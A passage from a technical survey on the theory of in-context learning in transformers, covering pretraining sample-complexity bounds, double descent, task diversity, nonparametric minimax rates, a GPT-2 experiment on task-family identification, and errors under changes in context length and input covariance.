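| r equal to 1/r, the rest zero (N ≤ r ≤ d) | N/r + T_eff/r² if T_eff ≤ r², and r²/T_eff if T_eff > r² |
| i⁻ᵃ with a > 1 | T_eff^(1/a − 1) · (1 + N^(−1/a) log T_eff + T_eff^(−1/(2a)) N^(2 − 1/(2a))) |
| 2⁻ⁱ | (N² + log² T_eff)/T_eff |

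The last two rows assume that T_eff is much larger than N³. Neither row contains d, so adding many more inputs would not increase the number of pretraining tasks the layer needs, provided that those inputs have small variances.

In the first row, the bound rises with T_eff until T_eff reaches r², because training adds noise before it adds anything useful. Predicting zero is nearly optimal here, with excess risk only of order N/r, because N examples in r ≥ N equally important directions give little information about β. The bound falls below N/r again only when T_eff exceeds about r³/N.

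In the second row, the term with N^(2 − 1/(2a)) dominates until T_eff reaches about N^(4a − 1), which is N⁷ for a = 2. So at realistic sizes, the error depends strongly on the context length.

In the main simulation of Wu and colleagues, d = 100, N = 200 and the eigenvalues are 2⁻ⁱ. For 100,000 prompts and their initial step size of γ₀ = 0.1, the formula gives D_eff ≈ 21, although Γ has 10,000 entries. The variance term is then about 0.005. The bias is about 0.055, because the directions from the fourth onwards are only partly fitted. Raising γ₀ to 0.5 would increase the variance term to 0.008 but reduce the bias to 0.026, giving a smaller total. Yet Wu and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.005 to 0.5 and found that 0.1 worked best, so the hidden constants matter when choosing γ₀.

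As the theory predicts, the error in the paper's experiments hardly changed as d increased from 10 to 100, with eigenvalues of either 2⁻ⁱ or i⁻². Like the linear layer, a three-layer softmax transformer with d = 20 and eigenvalues i⁻⁴ approached ridge regression as the number of tasks grew.

### An exact formula in high dimension

Lu and colleagues compute the risk itself instead of a bound. They let d grow with N/d, K/d and T/d² held fixed, where K is the number of distinct tasks. They use these ratios because estimating β takes about d examples, estimating the covariance of the tasks takes about d different tasks, and Γ has about d² entries to fit. Their inputs are uncorrelated, and the signal variance is 1.

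They also train differently, by finding the Γ that minimises the squared error on a fixed set of T prompts plus a small ridge penalty on Γ, instead of running SGD with fresh prompts. This penalty acts during pretraining and is unrelated to λ. Because the prediction is linear in Γ, pretraining is itself a ridge regression with about d² coefficients.

Their formula is long, but it simplifies when every prompt has a new task and the pretraining penalty goes to zero. Let g = 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/N) be the multiple of the identity in Γ*, and R* = 1 + σ² − g the risk of Γ* measured against y, both in the high-dimensional limit. The risk of the pretrained layer is

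R* · T/(T − d²) for T > d²,

g(1 − T/d²) + R*/(1 − T/d²) for T < d².

Above d² prompts, the pretraining error is thus R*·d²/(T − d²). In the running example this gives the following risks against y, where always predicting zero has a risk of 1.25:

| Prompts T | N = 20 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.58 | 1.09 |
| 90 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 110 | 7.0 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1.27 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.343 |
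| 10,000 | 0.641 | 0.312 |
| Unlimited | 0.635 | 0.309 |

The risk is infinite at T = d² = 100 and falls again beyond it, a pattern called double descent. With fewer than d² prompts, many matrices fit the query labels exactly, and training finds the smallest. Near d², only one matrix fits, and its entries must be huge to reproduce the noise in the labels. With more prompts, no matrix fits all the labels, and the noise averages out. For N = 200, the risk first falls to a minimum of about 1.08 near 43 prompts. The first descent can be missing, as for N = 20, where the risk rises from the start and the layer does better than predicting zero only after about 200 prompts.

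Simulations with d = 100 follow the theoretical curves closely, and a larger pretraining penalty lowers the peak, as the theory predicts. Lu and colleagues also trained full attention layers and small softmax transformers on fixed sets of prompts with d = 20, 40 and 80, and all of them showed double descent. The peak should scale as d². The fitted exponents were 1.87 for full linear attention, 1.66 for softmax attention alone, and 2.13 and 2.08 for transformers with two and three blocks. The value for softmax attention alone is low enough to leave some doubt that its scaling is exactly quadratic.

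Parts of the derivation use heuristics that Lu and colleagues call plausible but not rigorous. They also doubt that double descent will appear when each prompt is used only once, as in most language-model training.

### When tasks repeat

The formula also covers pretraining on a finite pool of K tasks, followed by a test on new ones. A linear layer cannot store the individual tasks. With unlimited prompts, its best matrix depends on the pool only through the average B of ββᵀ over the K vectors. For H = I it is

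Γ_B = B(((N+1)/N)B + ((tr B + σ²)/N)I)⁻¹,

which becomes Γ* when B = ψ²I. If K < d, the K vectors leave some directions empty, and Γ_B returns zero there. A new task has a fraction 1 − K/d of its variance in those directions, and the layer cannot recover it from any context.

To measure this, Lu and colleagues subtract the risk on tasks from the pool from the risk on new tasks. For long contexts and many prompts, their formula gives a difference of about

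(1 − K/d)(1 + (σ²/(1 + σ²)) · Nd/T) for K < d,

and zero for K > d. (They print the ratio Nd/T upside down, which would contradict their own result that the error diverges for long contexts and fixed T.) The change at K = d is a phase transition, and it becomes sharp only as the context grows. At finite context lengths the difference falls roughly as d/K. A predictor that memorises the pool would need exponentially many tasks to close the same gap.

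For the running example, the formula gives the increase in risk on new tasks caused by a finite pool, even with unlimited prompts:

| Distinct tasks K | N = 20 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.472 |
| 10 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| 20 | 0.068 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

For N = 20, pretraining on 10,000 prompts built from 20 tasks is worse than pretraining on 1,000 prompts that each have a new task. A small pool of tasks also makes the pretraining error larger. For very long contexts, this error grows by a factor of K/(K − d), so it doubles when K = 2d. With few tasks, a longer pretraining context can raise the risk.

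In a two-block softmax transformer, the difference between new and old tasks also fell towards zero as K grew, at about the same K/d for d = 20, 40 and 80. It approached zero before K reached d, which suggests that the deeper network needs fewer tasks than the linear layer. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the set-up to tasks with their own covariance.

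### Low-rank tasks

Related tasks often vary in only a few directions. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, study coefficient vectors that all lie in one subspace of dimension r < d. The layer can learn this subspace and discard the part of u outside it.

The layer learns to suppress components outside the subspace only because its pretraining contexts are finite. If each context were infinitely long, u would equal β exactly, and no training prompt would have a component outside the subspace. The loss would then not constrain how Γ treats such components, so those weights would keep their random starting values and amplify noise when the layer later receives a short context. With finite N, u has some noise in every direction, and the layer learns to suppress it. The I/N term in Γ_B does this by acting like a ridge penalty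 that weakens as the context grows.

Takanami and colleagues confirmed the effect by training one layer on the exact coefficient vectors and others on finite contexts, with d = 40, K = 60, T = 2,400 and a context of 160 examples at inference. For r < d, the layer trained on exact vectors did worse than the others on new tasks from the subspace, and the others improved as their pretraining contexts became longer. Pretraining contexts can therefore be very long, provided some randomness remains. The regularising effect comes from finite N, so it doesn't justify using fewer prompts.

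With very long pretraining contexts, noiseless labels, r < K and T > d², the risk on a new task from the subspace is

(r/M)(1 + (1 − r/d)/(T/d² − 1)),

where M is the context length at inference. For d = 10, M = 20 and T = 1,000, this is 0.109 when r = 2, compared with 0.5 for tasks of full rank. The specialised layer pays for this on tasks outside the subspace. For tasks drawn from all ten dimensions, its risk is 0.93, almost as bad as predicting zero.

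The transition now occurs at K = r instead of K = d. When K < r, the pool does not span the subspace, and new tasks lose a fraction of about 1 − K/r. Low-rank structure reduces the number of different tasks needed, but these formulas still require T to exceed d² because Γ has the same number of entries. The derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and simulations agree with its results. A one-layer softmax model with d = 20 also did better on tasks of lower rank, but without a sharp transition.

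### Choosing T from a bound or a formula

The three results give very different answers for uncorrelated inputs and a pretraining error of 0.01:

| Source | N = 20 | N = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, κ = 1, no constants or logarithms | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wu and colleagues, no constant, T_eff = T/log T | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Wu and colleagues, no constant or logarithm | 12,500 | 12,500 |
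| Lu and colleagues | 6,450 | 3,190 |

Only the last row estimates how many prompts are actually needed, and with ten dimensions the true number will be somewhat higher. The other rows show how T must grow when d, N or the accuracy changes, but their hidden constants could change the values by a large factor. The prompt counts in those rows are sufficient, but a run with fewer prompts may still succeed.

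In the exact formula, the error is proportional to R*, the risk that remains after the layer has used the context, so longer contexts halve the number of prompts needed in this example. The bound of Wu and colleagues misses this effect because its variance term uses the full label variance, which does not depend on N. The formula also gives a reason to avoid a fixed data set of about d² prompts, where adding data can make the layer worse.

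The bound holds at any finite d, for correlated inputs and for single-pass SGD. With eigenvalues 2⁻ⁱ and d = 100, the rule T ≫ d² would require far more than 10,000 prompts, while D_eff is only about 21. For such inputs, R*·D_eff/T is a plausible rough estimate, but neither theory proves it.

These counts are for one query per prompt. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* finds that with about d queries per prompt, about d prompts are enough, which reduces the total tokens from order d³ to d². The gradient noise is proportional to 1 + d/k for k queries, so in the running example ten queries per prompt reduce it by a factor of about 5.5. More queries than that help little because they all share the same context and β. Transformers trained on every prefix of a sequence, like those of Garg and colleagues, also get many error signals from each prompt.

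## Adding approximation and sampling errors into one bound

So far the labels have been linear in x, which let attention regress on the inputs directly. If the tasks are nonlinear functions of x, the model also has to learn features on which linear regression works. A network turns each input into m features, attention regresses on them, and pretraining fits both the network and the attention layer from T prompts. A full bound has to add the errors from the features, the regression and the pretraining.

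### The general decomposition

Let R(f) be the expected squared error of a network f, and R̂(f) its average over the T pretraining prompts. Let f̂ be the network in the allowed class with the lowest R̂, and let f̃ be any fixed network in the class, usually one with hand-set weights. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, start from the identity

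R(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R̂(f̂)] + [R̂(f̂) − R̂(f̃)] + [R̂(f̃) − R(f̃)] + R(f̃).

The second bracket is at most zero because f̂ minimises R̂. The third averages to zero because f̃ does not depend on the prompts. The first is harder to control because f̂ depends on the same prompts that R̂ averages over. Uniform convergence limits it to order √(log 𝒩/T), as in the pretraining bound of Bai and colleagues. Here 𝒩 is the covering number, the number of functions needed for every network in the class to be within a small distance ε of at least one of them. For a network with p bounded weights, log 𝒩 is roughly p times a logarithm.

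For squared loss the square root is avoidable. Let b be the Bayes predictor. On one prompt, the loss of f exceeds that of b by

(f − y)² − (b − y)² = (f − b)(f + b − 2y).

If labels and predictions are bounded, the variance of this difference is at most a constant times E[(f − b)²], which is the Bayes gap of f. The average over T prompts is therefore much less noisy for networks close to the Bayes predictor. A standard argument turns this into

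E[gap(f̂)] ≤ 2·gap(f̃) + C·(log 𝒩/T + ε).

We accept the factor of 2 in exchange for replacing 1/√T with 1/T. We still have to choose a class that contains a good f̃ but has a small covering number.

### A deep network followed by linear attention

Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, carry this out for a deep ReLU network φ with m outputs, followed by one linear attention layer. A task is a function Σⱼ βⱼgⱼ(x), where all tasks share the basis functions gⱼ and each has its own random coefficients βⱼ. The model predicts

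ŷ = ⟨Γ · (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢφ(xᵢ), φ(x)⟩

and clips the result to a fixed range. This is the earlier formula for linear attention with φ(x) in place of x and an m by m matrix Γ.

For the hand-set network f̃, φ approximates m of the basis functions and the attention matrix is

Γ = (F + V⁻¹/N)⁻¹,

where F is the covariance of the features and V that of their coefficients. The second term acts as a ridge penalty. It shrinks features with typically small coefficients more strongly, and it fades as the context grows. Like the Γ* of the linear case, this matrix uses the average covariance of the features and not the covariance in the current context.

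Kim and colleagues describe the choice as an approximate generalisation of Γ*. For linear tasks, F = H and V = ψ²I, so the penalty is 1/(ψ²N). The exact formula has the label variance in place of the 1, plus a small term H/N. In the running example with 20 examples, the approximate matrix is 0.667 times the identity instead of 0.597, which raises the risk from 0.403 to 0.411, an acceptable increase for an upper bound.

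Their main theorem takes tasks from a Besov space on the unit cube. Roughly, these are functions with smoothness α that may be rougher in some places than in others. The basis functions are B-splines, piecewise polynomial bumps on finer and finer grids. If N is at least of order m log m, the risk against the noiseless value is at most a constant times

m^(−2α/d) + (m log m)/N + (m² log m)/T.

The first term is the error from approximating the target function with m bump features. The grid cells have width about m^(−1/d), so the best fit to a function of smoothness α has an error of about m^(−α/d), which contributes m^(−2α/d) to the bound when squared. The network also only approximates the bumps. An error of δ in each one adds about m²δ² to the risk, but the required depth grows only as log(1/δ), so this part can be made negligible.

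The second term comes from the finite context. The covariance of the features in N examples differs from F, and the labels contain noise. Both effects are of order m/N, and the logarithm comes from a concentration inequality for random matrices.

The third term is log 𝒩/T. The m² entries of Γ contribute m² log m to log 𝒩, while the feature network contributes only about m log m, so Kim and colleagues suggest that a low-rank attention matrix could reduce the number of tasks needed. For linear tasks, the features are the d inputs themselves, so the first term vanishes and the third becomes d²/T up to a logarithmic factor. The linear theory gives the same scaling for uncorrelated inputs.

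### Balancing the three terms

More features reduce the first term and increase the other two. Ignoring logarithms, the first two are equal when m^(−2α/d) = m/N, which gives

m = N^(d/(2α+d)) and a risk of order N^(−2α/(2α+d)).

The third term is no larger than the second if T is at least mN = N^((2α+2d)/(2α+d)). The bound then has the minimax rate, the lowest worst-case risk any method can achieve from N examples of such a function. If T is smaller, fewer features are better, and the rate becomes T^(−α/(α+d)). A longer context does not improve it.

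Ignoring all constants, the approximation and sampling errors for α = 1, d = 2 and N = 200 balance at 14 features and 2,800 prompts, with a risk of about 0.07. For d = 10, they balance at 83 features and 16,500 prompts, with a risk of 0.41. The linear layer of the running example reaches a risk of 0.063 in ten dimensions because its tasks require only ten features.

Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for any method that learns from T pretraining tasks and N examples of a new task, so no amount of pretraining improves the exponent for this class.

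Pretraining helps more when the model doesn't know the basis beforehand. Suppose the gⱼ are arbitrary functions of lower smoothness τ < α. A method that sees only the context can then guarantee a risk no better than N^(−2τ/(2τ+d)), while a pretrained model that has learned the basis still achieves N^(−2α/(2α+d)). With τ = 1/2, α = 1, d = 2 and N = 200, these rates are 0.17 and 0.07. But the feature network has to represent rough functions, so the number of prompts known to suffice rises from N^1.5 to N⁴, or 1.6 billion. The lower bound is consistent with as few as N^0.5, about 14. Kim and colleagues do not resolve this difference.

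Fixed features also make the rate worse than the minimax rate for Besov spaces with p < 2, which contain functions with isolated sharp changes. An ordinary neural network can place its features where such a function is rough, but a pretrained model cannot change its features at inference.

The theorem's main weakness for comparison with ridge regression is that it bounds the whole risk and not the Bayes gap. Its second term covers both the posterior variance and the extra error of a fixed Γ, since both are of order m/N. Ridge regression on the same m features would satisfy the same bound, so a model can satisfy it and still have several times the Bayes risk.

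### Uniform attention and the Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki bound the gap itself. In their network, attention gives every example the same weight:

f(P) = ρ( (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ), x ).

The encoder φ maps each example, including its label, to m non-negative features that sum to one. The decoder ρ, another ReLU network, receives the query and the average of these feature vectors over the examples. Equal weights are enough because the order of the examples carries no information. By Jensen's inequality, averaging any predictor over all orderings of the context never raises its risk, and the Bayes predictor doesn't depend on the order.

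Training minimises the squared error over every prefix of the T prompts. Write D = d + 1 for the dimension of an example. Theorem 3.2 assumes that the Bayes predictor is Hölder continuous with exponent α between 0 and 1, so that moving the examples and the query by small distances changes the prediction by at most L times the average of those distances to the power α. The expected Bayes gap, averaged over context lengths up to N, is then at most of order

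m^(−2α/D) + m/(NT) + 1/T,

up to logarithms.

The first term comes from a hand-set encoder, a soft histogram that divides the space of examples into m cells of width about m^(−1/D). The average of φ gives the share of the context in each cell. Two contexts with the same histogram differ only in where examples lie within the cells, so by the Hölder condition their Bayes predictions differ by about m^(−α/D). The decoder then only has to map histograms to predictions.

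The second term divides the encoder's roughly m parameters by NT, the total number of labels. Labels in one prompt are not independent because they share a task, but the Bayes predictor's error on the next label has mean zero given everything before it. Sequential learning theory uses this property to count each label as new information. The last term remains because there are only T independent prompts, however long they are.

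Setting the first two terms equal gives m = (NT)^(D/(D+2α)) and a bound of order

(NT)^(−2α/(D+2α)) + 1/T.

For d = 10, α = 1, N = 200 and T = 10,000, the terms without their constants are:

| Features m | m^(−2/11) | m/(NT) | 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.285 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| 50,000 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.0001 |
| 215,000 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.081 | 0.500 | 0.0001 |

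The sum is lowest, at about 0.165, near 50,000 features, where the approximation term dominates. Reducing (NT)^(−2/13) to 0.01 requires NT = 10¹³, or 50 billion prompts of 200 examples each. With a single input dimension, two million labels would reduce the corresponding expression to 0.0007.

The 1/T term dominates only if N exceeds T^(D/2α). Because α ≤ 1 and D ≥ 2, this requires a context length greater than the number of pretraining prompts. In practice, the bound therefore depends on the product NT, so doubling the pretraining context length has the same effect on it as doubling the number of prompts.

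On linear tasks, the general theorem is much weaker than the linear theory. With the same N and T, the one-layer linear model of the running example has a Bayes gap of about 0.05, most of it approximation error. Its pretraining error falls as 1/T because the architecture already contains the assumption that the tasks are linear.

### Identifying the type of task

Wakayama and Suzuki also let the prompts come from J families of tasks, for example linear functions and functions of some other form. The Bayes predictor then has to work out the family as well as the coefficients. Theorem 3.3 bounds the cost of doing so. If the true family has prior probability a and all task functions lie between −B and B, the posterior variance after n examples is at most the minimax risk of the true family plus

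5B² [ ((1 − a)/a) e^(−Δn/2) + (J − 1) e^(−Cn) ].

Here Δ is the smallest average amount by which one more example shifts the log-likelihood from a wrong family towards the true one. The rate C is the minimum of Δⱼ²/(8(νⱼ² + bⱼΔⱼ/2)) over the wrong families, where νⱼ and bⱼ describe how much the shift varies between examples. The theorem requires every new example to favour the true family on average, whatever came before it.

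The extra term falls exponentially, and the context length needed to make it small grows only as log J, but the constants are conservative. With two equally likely families and B = Δ = ν = b = 1, C is 1/12, and the bound falls to 0.01 only after about 75 examples. The exponential rate is still much faster than the (log J/N)^(1/3) rate that Bai and colleagues guarantee for choosing among J ridge penalties, but it applies to the exact Bayes predictor, not to a constructed network.

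### The GPT-2 experiment

To test both theorems, Wakayama and Suzuki trained GPT-2 models with 12 layers and no positional embeddings on two families of regression tasks with d = 5. Labels were linear in x in one family and in tanh(x) in the other, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. Both families have Gaussian coefficients, so the Bayes prediction has a closed form.

They varied T from 128 to 8,192 at context lengths of 5, 10 and 15, and varied N from 1 to 14 with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 prompts. The Bayes gap generally fell in both directions. They then fitted three formulas to the pooled results:

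| Fitted formula for the Bayes gap | R² |
|---|---|
| a + b(NT)^(−β) + c/T | 0.912 |
| a + bT^(−β) | 0.030 |
| a + cN^(−γ) | 0.016 |

The fit shows that both N and T matter, but it is weaker evidence that they matter through their product, because each of the two alternatives omits a variable that the experiment deliberately varied. Comparison with a formula that has separate powers of N and T would have been a harder test. Wakayama and Suzuki decline to treat the fit as "evidence that the constants or exponents in the upper bound are tight". The theorem also doesn't cover this set-up, since the models use softmax attention and the inputs are Gaussian and so unbounded. Each run drew 640,000 prompts in total, so training passed through the smallest data set 5,000 times.

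A separate model, trained on 12.8 million fresh prompts, had a Bayes gap below 0.01. After three or four examples, its error was close to that of a Bayes predictor given the family. The two families were easy to distinguish because their coefficients had means of 3 and −3.

A harder version had three families and more noise:

| Noise σ | Posterior weight on wrong families, 3 examples | Same, 5 examples | Transformer's error, 5 examples | Bayes error | Bayes error, family known |
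|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.0010 | 0.156 | 0.109 | 0.013 |
| 0.3 | 0.080 | 0.0025 | 0.282 | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 0.0054 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 0.314 |

As the theorem predicts, the weight on wrong families falls quickly, though more slowly when there is more noise. But even a small weight can add a lot of error. At σ = 0.1, the wrong families have only 0.1 per cent of the weight after five examples, yet the Bayes error is still eight times what it would be if the family were known.

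### Fewer parameters and fewer prompts

Both general bounds pay for a large number of features. Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, reach the minimax rate with a number of parameters that grows only as log N. Their hand-set network stores no global basis. It fits a polynomial around the query, giving nearby examples more weight:

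1. Three blocks (an attention layer and a small feed-forward network each) compute each example's position relative to the query and its weight, which is zero beyond a distance of about N^(−1/(2α+d)).
2. About log N further blocks compute the powers and products of these positions that the polynomial needs.
3. Another log N or so run gradient descent on the weighted least squares problem.

The last step uses the same construction that builds ridge regression from attention layers. The feed-forward networks apply the same weights to every example, so the parameter count stays low, and log 𝒩 is only of order log³N. The sufficient number of prompts is then log³N divided by the target risk.

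Ching and colleagues compare this with Kim's theorem and with a 2025 result by Shen and colleagues, whose transformer averages the labels of nearby examples. For α = 1 and N = 200, including logarithms but no other constants, the sufficient numbers of prompts are:

| | Sufficient T | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | N^((2α+2d)/(2α+d)) log N | 15,000 | 88,000 |
| Shen and colleagues | N^((6α+d)/(2α+d)) log N | 212,000 | 6,200 |
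| Ching and colleagues | N^(2α/(2α+d)) log³N | 2,100 | 360 |

The last two counts fall as the dimension grows because the minimax risk rises, from about 0.07 for d = 2 to 0.41 for d = 10, which makes the target easier to meet.

In a simulation with d = 3 and 15 to 35 examples, a 12-block linear attention transformer had a lower error than a cross-validated local cubic fit. This is plausible because the transformer can learn the distribution of tasks, which a local polynomial doesn't use. But the transformer was trained on 32 million sequences, so the simulation doesn't test whether counts like those in the table are enough.

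Hsu and colleagues build the features with attention itself. For tasks with one input variable that lie within δ of a polynomial of fixed degree, ReLU attention heads compute the powers of x exactly, and a final linear attention layer regresses on them. Up to logarithms, their bound is

1/N + δ² + √(N/T).

The N under the root appears because the construction needs more heads for longer contexts, and the root comes from the uniform bound on R − R̂. In experiments with degree-4 polynomials, the error fell as 1/T, which is consistent with the sharper argument.

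The labels in this model have no noise, so if δ = 0, five examples determine a polynomial of degree 4, and the Bayes risk is zero from then on. The whole 1/N term is therefore approximation error from using one fixed Γ instead of inverting the covariance of the current context.

### Structure shared across tasks

In the minimax results, each new task could be almost any smooth function. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, assume instead that the tasks form a small family. For every radius r, some set of about r^(−k) functions includes at least one within r of each task, where k is the family's intrinsic dimension. The family need not be linear.

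Their transformer stores such a set of anchor functions in its weights. It compares the context with every anchor, gives the closest ones large softmax weights, and averages the anchors' values at the query. The context only has to locate the task within the family. Up to logarithms, the risk after pretraining is at most of order

N^(−1/3) + (N²/T)^(2/(q+2)),  q = k + 3d/α,

where d may be the intrinsic dimension of the inputs if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

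The exponent 1/3 doesn't depend on any dimension, but it exceeds the minimax exponent 2α/(2α+d) only if d > 4α. The dimension instead affects how large T must be. For k = 2, d = 10, α = 1 and N = 200, the second term is as small as the first only when T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁷. The rate is also unlikely to be the best possible, because the bound covers linear tasks with bounded coefficients, where k = d, and ridge regression on these tasks has a risk of order 1/N.

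An experiment with quadratic polynomials in five variables shows the benefit of shared structure more directly. These polynomials have 21 coefficients, but the test tasks came from a hidden two-dimensional subspace. Shi and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained on that subspace with one pretrained on all quadratics and with ridge regression on all 21 features:

| Examples | Pretrained on the subspace | Pretrained on all quadratics | Ridge regression, 21 features |
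|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.667 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.500 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.017 | 0.355 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.016 | 0.267 | 0.038 |

With four examples, the first transformer has about an eighth of the error of ridge regression. But ridge regression on 21 features is the wrong baseline for measuring the Bayes gap here. Two noiseless examples are normally enough to determine two coefficients, so a predictor that knew the subspace would make no error in any of these rows. The remaining error of 0.016 at 20 examples is therefore entirely Bayes gap.

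### Assumptions about data, smoothness and training

None of these theorems covers the Gaussian model exactly, because all of them assume bounded inputs or features. Kim and colleagues also assume bounded label noise and an input density that is bounded above and away from zero on the unit cube, as do Ching and colleagues. Kim and colleagues call the noise bound a technicality, needed because the labels are part of the network's input. Wakayama and Suzuki allow sub-Gaussian noise but assume bounded task functions, while Hsu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume noiseless labels. Covering Gaussian data would require an additional argument like that of Bai and colleagues, who choose bounds that prompts violate only with small probability.

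Most of the theorems require smooth tasks, but Wakayama and Suzuki require a smooth Bayes predictor, and they expect common families such as linear regression to qualify. Ridge regression meets their condition on all bounded contexts only if the constant L grows with the context length. If n examples all have x = 0 and y = 0, the ridge slope is zero, and replacing one of them with (1, 1) changes the slope to 1/(1 + λ), or 0.29 for λ = 2.5, whatever n is. The condition allows a change of at most about 1.4L/n when α = 1, so L must be at least n/5. The histogram argument gives an approximation error that scales with L². Such contexts are very rare, and a condition that holds only for typical contexts might be enough, but the theorem as stated requires the condition to hold for all contexts.

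The largest assumption behind the bounds in this section so far is that training finds the network with the lowest pretraining loss in a class with prescribed sizes and weight limits. Ching and colleagues relax this slightly, to any network whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most the target risk. Neither they nor Kim and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds such a network.

*Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee for gradient-based pretraining in a narrower setting. Each task applies a polynomial to ⟨x, β⟩, the component of a Gaussian input x along a direction β, and all the β lie in one subspace of dimension r, much smaller than d. A number of pretraining tasks that grows as a power of d suffices. The exponent depends on the lowest-degree term in the polynomial's Hermite expansion,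 a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The context length the theorem requires at inference depends on r and the polynomial's degree but not on d, whereas any method that sees only the context needs at least on the order of d examples.

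## When inference prompts differ from pretraining prompts

Most of the bounds so far assume that inference prompts come from the pretraining distribution. When they don't, a pretrained layer still has the weights it learned in pretraining, and each kind of change in the distribution adds its own error term.

### Longer and shorter contexts

The optimal matrix Γ* depends on the context length. Write Γ_N for the matrix that is best for N examples, and suppose the layer then receives contexts of M examples, dividing by M as before. With H = I, Γ_N is g_N times the identity, with g_N = N/(N + d + 1 + λ). By the excess-risk formula of Wu and colleagues, the layer's risk then exceeds that of Γ_M by ψ²d(g_N − g_M)²/g_M. Adding the lowest possible risk at length M gives the total

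ψ²d [ (1 − g_N)² + g_N²(d + 1 + λ)/M ].

Only the second term falls as the context grows. In the running example the risks against the noiseless value are:

| Examples at inference | Layer pretrained at 20 | Layer pretrained at 200 | Layer pretrained at the same length | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.125 | 2.373 | 0.730 | 0.640 |
| 20 | 0.403 | 0.596 | 0.403 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 0.259 | 0.241 | 0.213 | 0.058 |
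| 200 | 0.186 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.162 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The layer pretrained on 20 examples multiplies its estimate by 0.597 however much data it gets, so its error levels off at (1 − 0.597)² ≈ 0.162. The layer pretrained on 200 examples hardly shrinks its estimate, and with fewer than 12 examples it does worse than always predicting zero. Its error falls below the other layer's only at 45 examples.

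If the layer kept the factor 1/N from pretraining instead of dividing by M, the mismatch would be far worse. Going from 20 to 200 examples would then multiply the estimate by 5.97 and raise the risk to about 27.

For correlated inputs, Theorem 5.3 of Wu and colleagues gives the order of the risk. Let μ_n = σ²/(ψ²n), which is the ridge penalty per example. If the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, the risk is of the order of

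ψ² Σᵢ min{μ_M, hᵢ} + ψ²(μ_M − μ_N)² Σᵢ min{hᵢ/μ_N², 1/hᵢ} · min{hᵢ/μ_M, 1}.

The first sum is the rate of ridge regression with M examples. The second is the extra error from pretraining on prompts of length N instead of M, and it vanishes when M = N. Its size depends on how many input directions have a variance hᵢ between μ_N and μ_M. When M is much smaller than N, N examples would be enough to estimate the coefficient in each of these directions, so Γ_N barely shrinks it, but M examples are too few. Each direction then adds about ψ²μ_M to the error, whereas ridge regression would shrink the coefficient and add only ψ²hᵢ.

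Suppose the eigenvalues are hᵢ = i⁻ᵃ with a > 1, and the variances σ² and ψ² are of order 1. About N^(1/a) directions have a variance above 1/N, and each contributes an error of 1/M. The layer's risk is therefore of order N^(1/a)/M when M is well below N, while that of ridge regression is of order M^(1/a − 1). The layer's risk is larger by a factor of (N/M)^(1/a). For a = 2, a layer pretrained on 2,000 examples and used with 20 has about 10 times the risk of ridge regression, ignoring constants.

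The penalty is smaller if the eigenvalues fall as 2⁻ⁱ. The rates are then (log N)/M for the layer and (log M)/M for ridge regression, which differ by a factor of 2.5 for the same two lengths. With r equal eigenvalues, the two rates agree if r is below M or above N²/M. Between those values, by the theorem, the layer's risk is of a higher order than the risk of predicting zero.

Wu and colleagues work out these examples only for short contexts, but the theorem also covers long ones. As M goes to infinity, the second term tends to ψ² Σᵢ min{hᵢ, μ_N²/hᵢ}. For hᵢ = i⁻ᵃ and enough dimensions, this limit is of order N^(1/a − 1), the risk of ridge regression with N examples, and even an arbitrarily long context does not bring the layer's risk below that order.

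Zhang and colleagues, who proved that gradient flow reaches Γ*, have a bound with the same two parts. For noiseless labels and ψ² = 1, it is

(d + 1)tr(H)/M + (1 + 2d + d²κ)tr(H)/N²,

where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of H. The 1/N² looks faster than N^(1/a − 1), but for hᵢ = i⁻ᵃ the factor κ equals dᵃ. The bound becomes small only when N is large enough to estimate even the weakest direction.

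### Inputs with a different covariance

Ridge regression needs no adjustment when H changes, but the layer's matrix still approximates the inverse of the old H. Zhang and colleagues show the effect by multiplying all inputs at inference by a constant c. With long contexts in both pretraining and inference, the layer's prediction approaches c²βᵀx instead of βᵀx. This rescaling does not affect least squares, so the test distinguishes the two algorithms even though they can make similar predictions on the original inputs.

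For finite contexts, let the new inputs have covariance aI. As a share of the new signal variance, the layer's risk is

(1 − g_N a)² + g_N²(a²(d + 1) + aλ)/M.

In the running example with 200 examples in both pretraining and inference, doubling the input variance raises this share from 6 to 98 per cent, while ridge regression loses less than 1 per cent. Errors can also cancel. A layer pretrained on 20 examples shrinks too much for long contexts, but doubling the input variance compensates for most of that, reducing its limiting error from 16 to 4 per cent.

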